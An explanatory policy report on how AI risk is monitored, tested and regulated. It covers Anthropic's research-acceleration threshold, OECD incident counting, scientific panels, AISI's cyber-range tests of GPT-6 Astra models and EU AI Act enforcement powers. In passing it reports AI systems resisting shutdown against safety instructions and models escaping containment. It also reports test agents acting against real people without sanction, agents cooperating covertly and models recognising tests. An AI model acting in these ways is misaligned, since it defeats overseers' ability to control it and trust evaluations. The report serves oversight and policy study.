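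METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but the amendment of 2 November came first, so Anthropic was already close to that decision. METR's work had a more visible effect on what the public knew. Anthropic had already published estimates of the acceleration in its system cards, at least 1.5 in one and about 1.7 in another, according to Mowshowitz. METR added results from unreleased models and a tentative figure for AI's share, and disclosed that the private August report had put the acceleration just below two.

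Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. In the filing it said it was still assessing the data and their implications and planning further reports. Two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and better internal testing of its safeguards. These plans could be valuable, particularly if Anthropic lets outsiders check whether it carries them out.

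Anthropic said in its 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company was also considering an update to its policy to preserve human control.

A slowdown seems less likely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as ruling out Anthropic slowing down alone. In his reading, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors are therefore funding the same acceleration that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning.

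## Observatories, incident databases and scientific panels

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic allowed it to. Most bodies that monitor AI have no such access and rely on what journalists, companies, governments and researchers have published. Some collect reports of harm, while others ask scientists to assess the evidence. Very few have a formal way to make an authority consider their findings.

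### How the OECD counts incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly high-income countries, runs the best-known observatory. Its website, OECD.AI, has a database of national AI strategies and policies, and governments supply much of the information. An official drafting rules on hiring software can look up other countries' policies, although an entry shows what a government has announced and not necessarily what it has done.

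The observatory also has a monitor for harm, which went online in 2023. The OECD wanted it to provide real-time evidence for decisions about policy and regulation, and to help with designing a common format for incident reports. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
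- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. If hiring software rejected qualified women because of their sex, that would be an incident, but the same fault would be a hazard if an engineer found it before any employer used the software.

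Suppose a newspaper reports that a retailer's hiring software marked down applicants over 50. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the story would go through five steps.

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles on the same story into an "event" and tags it by topic. The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
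2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about the retailer describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
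4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the count goes up by one.

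The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Newer models would probably make fewer sorting mistakes, but they would still depend on what the newspapers printed.

The OECD gives inconsistent figures for the result. Its description of the method gives around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, which is about 3,650 or 11,000 a year. Anyone who used the first figure for an earlier year and the second for a later one would see a threefold increase that may never have happened.

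### What the counts measure

The monitor's count depends on how much harm AI does and on how much of it journalists report. If 1,000 harmful events happen in one year and the press covers 5% of them, the monitor can find 50. If 1,100 happen the next year and the press covers 10%, the monitor can find 110. The count would more than double, although harmful events rose by only a tenth.

Coverage is also uneven across types of harm. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian will be in the news the same day, but wrongful rejections by hiring software are not counted until a journalist or a court discovers the pattern. Even then, a database might record 120 rejections as a single incident, the same as one arrest after a false facial recognition match.

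The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A lawsuit against the retailer three weeks after the first story could therefore count as a second incident, unless the last step caught the duplicate. The method also changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine learning techniques. Until the OECD finishes reclassifying the earlier entries, a graph that spans that date will partly reflect the change of method.

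The OECD openly describes its entries as a subset of what happens worldwide and a useful starting point. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. This treats the data as a record of press attention, which is much safer than using incident counts as probabilities, as Muhammad and colleagues do in their composite score.

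The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, using the format in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These additions should help it record harms that lead to court cases but aren't covered in the news. They would help less when people don't know that an AI system has harmed them.

### Two other collections

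A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it and which incident it describes. The first large batch came from an assistant who searched Google for key words from an existing set of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. Under the database's guidance, users should treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents in the industry.

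Human editors can catch mistakes that a language model misses, but they can't read 1,000 events a day. Researchers who looked for harm to workers in both collections found 600 incidents in the OECD's monitor with workers among the people affected, and assembled a set of 57 from the AI Incident Database. The two figures come from different ways of searching and labelling, so the gap mostly shows that neither can be read as the number of workers harmed by AI.

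UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has an observatory that collects information about countries. In its readiness assessments, national teams answer questions about their country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes the results. A ministry can use the results to see what it lacks. The assessments contain very little about any particular AI system, and a government can decline to be assessed.

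### Scientists who assess the evidence

A collection of incidents cannot establish whether a danger is growing or what causes it. Governments have asked panels of scientists to review the research and judge how strong it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research.

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and over 100 experts contribute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to judge before release how a model will behave afterwards.

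The UN's version has a broader membership and a formal mandate. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members from a list that the secretary-general proposed after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity, as the United Nations (2026) emphasised when it released their first findings on 1 July. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and it may not cover military uses of AI.

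The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that AI development is highly concentrated, with the United States holding 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

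The panel also found dozens of AI governance instruments in use around the world, but they were fragmented, and the people who use them rarely measure whether they work. It said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness and might issue a separate brief on the question. A government that adopts another standard or assessment therefore has little evidence that doing so will reduce harm.

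Policymakers face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need good evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel's own timetable illustrates the problem, because its first full report is not due until 2027. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued, systems would handle tasks three to eight times as long a year after the preliminary report. The panel can publish short briefs between the two reports, which should help.

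The panels are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and is a member of the EU's. That isn't improper, and he is one of many members on each. But a minister shouldn't treat the same warning from all three as three separate confirmations.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's Scientific Panel differs from the other two because it has a formal route to a regulator.

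| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The report's leadership chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission, after an open call |
| What it produces | A regular report | An annual report and shorter briefs | Advice, help with evaluations, and formal alerts |
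| Information from companies | Whatever they choose to share | Whatever they choose to share | The panel can ask the Commission to demand it |
| What can follow in law | Nothing | Nothing; governments discuss the findings | The Commission may investigate the model |

The European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, according to the Commission. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or closely associated European countries.

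The panel's main power is the qualified alert. The European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic risk category. A majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission "may" then demand documents, evaluate the model or request safeguards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, but it can also decide to do nothing.

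The panel needs evidence to issue an alert, and the companies have most of it. To get information from a company, a member working on a task needs the support of a third of the 60-member panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse. The panel therefore depends on the AI Office, the regulator it would be alerting, for access to much of the evidence. Members may start work on an alert without permission, but the rules provide pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members might reasonably give those tasks priority.

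In its accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026, the Commission mentions no qualified alert. But the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and afterwards contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

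This suggests the alert matters less when the regulator is already paying attention. The Commission can ask a company for information without an alert, and the incidents were in the news. A formal alert would be more valuable if the panel noticed a danger that the Commission had missed or had a political reason to ignore. It would not force the Commission to act, but officials would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them.

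### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 governments on 22 September. Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before companies release them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI, as paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports.

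The board did not yet exist in early December, when Solomon said the world needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Finland and Norway have a similar plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries had signed up by early October and the EU supported the plan, but the US government opposed international regulation as a threat to innovation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

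Solomon's description doesn't quite match Carney's comparison, because the Financial Stability Board does not test individual firms' products. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and the bodies that write financial standards. They make decisions by consensus, and those decisions have no legal force.

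The board's influence depends on other bodies' powers at every step. The board identifies a weakness in the financial system and asks a specialist body to write a standard. Members commit to put the standard into their own law, and national supervisors enforce it. Members then review one another's progress and publish the results, and the board reports to the G20 on which members have fallen behind.

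Being on the board's list of the world's most systemically important banks can cost a bank money. Supervisors expect listed banks to hold extra capital, starting at 1% of their risk-adjusted assets. A bank in the 1.5% group with €1 trillion of such assets would need an extra €15 billion. The board can't fine a bank that falls short, but the bank's national supervisor can restrict its dividends.

Several parts of this would transfer to AI fairly easily. A technology board could publish a list of the most capable models or developers, coordinate the work of national testing institutes, and review whether each member had kept its promises. Such a list would resemble the EU's category of models with systemic risk, but more countries would support it. The work would be manageable because there are few leading developers.

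Other parts would not transfer so easily. National financial supervisors already had strong legal powers before 2009, so the board only had to coordinate them, whereas most countries have no such supervisor for AI models. Banks also report their capital on a common scale, while AI experts still disagree about how to measure a dangerous capability. The financial board includes all the countries with major financial centres. If an AI board did not include the United States, no member could enforce its recommendations on most of the leading developers in their home country, though members could still impose conditions on sales in their own markets.

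On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of AI. The board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) summarises the letter. Bailey's most immediate concern was that the most advanced models could make cyberattacks more dangerous. He asked authorities to make it a priority to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models. He also wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks, and their critical technology suppliers to be resilient.

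The letter is a good example of how the board works. Bailey could raise AI with the people who run the world's largest economies, who could not easily dismiss him as an activist. But he could not order a developer to delay a model, and most of the ministers he wrote to don't supervise AI developers either. The board is still considering what it can do within its own mandate.

### Whether observation changes conduct

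People who run observatories and panels hope that published information will change what companies and governments do, and sometimes it does. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

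Within seven months all three companies had released new versions. In a follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, still had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Five companies are a small sample, and nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they might have been improving as well. Still, the follow-up is some of the best evidence that naming a product can get a company to fix it without a legal order.

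Published findings have also led companies to withdraw AI systems and regulators to issue orders. In 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had installed facial recognition in about 200 shops, and the company switched the system off. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. The press report had therefore benefited customers more than three years before the order.

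In early 2026, journalists and researchers documented that xAI's chatbot Grok would make sexualised images of real people on request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and EU legislators added a ban on such systems to an amendment they were already negotiating. The evidence was unusually easy to gather because people posted the images publicly.

Expert panels can also influence laws. After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senate Bill 53, a less strict bill that Newsom signed three months later, included all three. Because he had commissioned the report to get a different law, the experts probably had more influence on what the law contained than on whether California passed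 one.

These cases are well known partly because something happened afterwards, so they can't show how often a published finding has an effect. In each case, the findings were specific enough for somebody to act on. A company can fix a program that misclassifies darker-skinned women, and a regulator can ban a particular use of facial recognition. It is much less clear what anyone should do when the OECD's monitor finds 30 incidents in a day instead of 20. Incident databases are also late by design, since they record what others have already reported, though they can help a legislator find similar cases.

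The method is harder to apply to the most advanced models. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a set of photographs and access to products that anyone could buy. A researcher who suspects that an unreleased model is dangerous usually can't test it, and a journalist may not know that it exists. The EU's experts had to question OpenAI and Anthropic because only the companies could say how many times their models had escaped.

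## Bodies that test models, and the access they depend on

A testing institute produces its own evidence about a model, whereas an observatory relies on evidence that others publish. The institute's staff run two main kinds of test. A capability test, usually run with the model's safeguards switched off, measures what the model can do, such as break into a computer network. In a safeguard test, staff leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Both matter because strong safeguards may keep a dangerous capability from doing much harm, and weak ones matter less if the model can't do much. But for most of the leading models, the institute can run either kind of test only if the developer gives it access.

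### The institutes

Britain set up the first institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release, informs officials in Britain and allied countries about new risks, and has more than £15 million for research grants. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It isn't a regulator, so it can't force companies to give it access to a model or to delay a launch.

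The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the agency that wrote the voluntary risk management framework. It also began as a safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI is the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It assesses national security risks and compares American models with foreign ones. It has had much less money than AISI. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024.

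Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of institutes in 2024, and the members dropped "safety" from its name the following year. They share methods and run joint tests. In the first joint test, several institutes put the same questions to Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how much small differences in set-up change the results. The network has no power over developers, and many governments have little testing capacity to contribute. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI and found most of them relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

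### A test before release

The details vary, but a test before release usually involves the same six steps.

| Step | What happens | What the developer can refuse or shape |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The two sides settle what the institute may test and how it will protect secrets | Whether to sign, and which models and subjects to include |
| Version | The developer gives the institute access to a model, normally on the developer's own servers | Which version to supply, and whether to switch off its safeguards |
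| Time | The institute tests until an agreed date | When access starts, and when the model goes on sale |
| Tests | The institute designs and runs them | Usage limits, and access to the model's written reasoning |
| Report | The institute sends its findings to the developer | What to change in response |
| Publication | Either side may publish, subject to the agreement | What to include in its own system card, and which secrets the institute must leave out |

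The agreement to give access is the easiest step for a developer to refuse. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers told governments that they would cooperate on testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not given the British institute access to models before release. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. But in 2025 Google gave the British institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it, according to Time magazine. Britain's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed that July, is voluntary and not legally binding.

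The developer has a less obvious influence over which version of the model testers receive. Testers can try to get past a model's refusals themselves, but only the developer can easily supply a copy without safeguards. That version also needs to be close to the final one, because further training could add abilities that nobody outside the company has tested.

The institute has the most freedom in how it tests models. It can keep its questions secret, so that developers don't train their models on the answers, and it can use expertise that companies lack, including classified knowledge of weapons. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its tests as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Testing this way can be dangerous, and AISI wrote the report after agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

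Developers often fix the flaws that testers report. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tried to break the protections of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security weaknesses that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is probably the best argument for voluntary access, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix the problem and nobody needed to order it to. The same incentive may not work if the only remedy is to delay a product.

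Publication is harder to judge from outside because the full agreements are generally not public. Confidentiality is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But the rules of the test can also be kept secret. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models and decided not to release it. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed faced a demanding test.

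Tests before release also leave out what happens once customers connect a model to their own software. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting loss of control from public information. The researchers think outsiders could learn much from conversations that users post online and from some network records, but acknowledge that many of the most useful traces, such as the developer's internal logs, are closed. They suggest that independent monitors reach this material through testing institutes. Developers would then have to give the institutes continuing access to records of real use, which is much more access than a few days with a new model.

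### The hardest simulated network

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, shows how much an institute can learn when a developer cooperates. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that people or models can attack safely. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design.

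AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger defences than earlier ranges. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in the earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has no planted path. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, gave each model the goal of taking control of the research part of the network, and left it to work out how.

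| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

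GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is a small sample but a clear result. If the runs were independent, this gives 95% confidence that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less reliable because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

The test conditions matter more than the sample size. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. A real company might have noticed an intruder over 15 hours and cut it off. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a stage AISI had meant them to complete.

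Some of the test's other limits may have led it to understate what the models can do. A person guiding the model, a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved the results, and real companies often have old, badly maintained equipment that AISI left out. The test is strong evidence that these models can find their way through a well-built network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could do so against an alert defender. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on.

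Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. The twelve runs would have taken more than four days one after another, so the testers must have run several at once. OpenAI released the model about a week after the tests, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after the release, when customers were already using the model.

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Once a model solves a range every time, the range can't measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of automated research, and a public institute has fewer staff to keep building replacements.

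### What the "Critical" rating required

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own framework. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The test resembles the second criterion much more than the first.

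*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the company observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This may be compatible with AISI's finding, because the two used different targets and a set-up error made AISI's range easier. There is no agreed definition of a hardened target, so OpenAI had to decide for itself whether the evidence was sufficient, and it made the cautious choice of the higher rating.

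Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened the model's isolation, encrypted its saved copies and monitored its use of tools. OpenAI also required the model to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff could use it.

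For the public version, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. In the company's own tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer of protection. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would have it within days.

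The rating changed what OpenAI did, but the obligation came from a policy that OpenAI wrote and can revise, and OpenAI decided when it had done enough. AISI's support for the rating created no further obligation. That support was useful as independent confirmation, because a company might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers or understate them to avoid expensive safeguards.

The case was also easy because AISI and OpenAI agreed. If AISI had concluded that OpenAI had rated a model too low, it could have told the company, warned ministers and perhaps published its results, but OpenAI could still have gone ahead with the model.

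The British government directed its public response mainly at possible victims. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations of every kind that the risks they face have changed. The advice is sensible because other developers will probably reach the same level of capability, and a company can improve its defences without waiting for a law. But it leaves the cost of defence with the organisations that might be attacked, including many that have never used an OpenAI product.

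### From tests to standards

Irregular's and AISI's findings would be much easier to compare if both had used the same definition of a hardened target. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. Testing institutes are well placed to help because they have learned from experience which methods work. They can also spread a method without going through a committee. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and the laboratories that adopt it run their evaluations in more similar ways.

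*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries through which the institutes could contribute to formal standards. It rates each group on how quickly the group could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
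|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

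These are a policy brief's judgements rather than measurements, but the trade-off is real. A small group of institutes that already test models together could agree on a method in months and revise it when newer models made it outdated, whereas ISO and IEC normally revise their standards every five years. But the excluded countries would have little reason to accept the result, particularly if their own companies had to follow it. The brief recommends using all three groups for different subjects and having the institutes keep the work consistent.

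Having the smallest group set the thresholds is questionable. The brief's reasoning is that countries with similar values and a similar appetite for risk will agree more easily. That is true, but a safety threshold determines how much danger everyone has to live with, including people in countries outside the group. Expertise can show how to measure whether a model gives a novice useful help with a weapon, but not how much help is too much. It would make more sense for the institutes to write the measurement methods, where speed and skill matter most, and for a broader body to debate the thresholds.

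This division would also fit Roberts and Ziosi's proposal that testing institutes handle the fast-changing methods and ISO the settled ones. However, an institute that depends on developers' goodwill may hesitate to propose a test that those developers' models would fail, so its independence in writing standards depends partly on the terms of its access.

### Voluntary access and a legal right to test

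The case for voluntary access is mostly practical. Developers know their models best, and a cooperative company can supply a version without safeguards, explain odd results and fix faults before launch. A company that has to admit inspectors may give them only what the law requires. Governments can also start voluntary testing immediately, and AISI could hardly have tested so many models if it had waited for legislation.

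The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can withdraw its cooperation when it matters most. A company that is behind its rivals has a reason to skip a test that might delay its launch, and a careful company loses time to rivals that skip theirs. A legal duty on every developer to allow testing would remove this disadvantage, which may be one reason some companies support stronger public testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, calls for governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release.

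Open-weight models are a partial exception, because an institute can download and test them without asking anybody. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber capability by less than they had in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. But by the time an institute can download a model, everyone else can too, so a bad test result comes too late to keep the weights private.

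The EU has the clearest legal right to test. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has received is insufficient. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

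A developer can refuse AISI's request for a version of a model without safeguards, but if the AI Office makes the same request, the developer must comply or argue that it is unlawful. The office can also choose to test a model against its developer's wishes. Voluntary schemes are worst at reaching such models, because the companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones with the least to hide.

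But the Act leaves out models still in research or prototyping, so the AI Office's clearest power to demand access begins once a model is on the market. AISI, by contrast, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before customers did. The AI Office also has to be able to use the access it demands. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluations and related work, much less than AISI's budget for a single year.

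The two kinds of access would work best together, with routine cooperation before release and a legal right to compel access if a developer refuses. The European power already makes refusal costly for anyone who sells in the EU. Extending it to unreleased models would cover the period when a bad test result can still prevent harm. The AI Office would then need a larger staff and much stronger security, because it would be handling some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

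## From a finding to an order: how the rules are enforced

A testing institute such as AISI can report that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the developer to do anything. In the EU, the European Commission has that power over general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it applies to American companies too.

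### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has five main powers, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Required measures | 93 | Tell the company to meet its duties, or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found |
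| Restriction or withdrawal | 93 | Have the company limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers the company's commitments under the code of practice when setting the amount.

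The Commission's other powers have force because it can fine companies. Under Article 93, it can only "request" measures, but it can fine a company that does not carry them out. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

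The European Union's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. The details are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system's internal state while testers interact with it. It can ask for at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so that the company cannot work out which questions to prepare for. Its decision can also specify a minimum speed and capacity, so that a slow connection or a strict usage limit does not delay the tests.

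The Commission does not have to use its powers in the order the table lists them. It can request information and evaluate a model before it opens the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can skip most of the steps, make a preliminary finding that a company has broken the law, and keep the model off the market while it investigates.

Formal proceedings are slower. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the evidence, but only named outside advisers may read the confidential parts. The company can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding instead of continuing the case. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the company breaks those commitments or if the decision was based on misleading information. The Commission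 has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

### National authorities and American states

The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including hiring software. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

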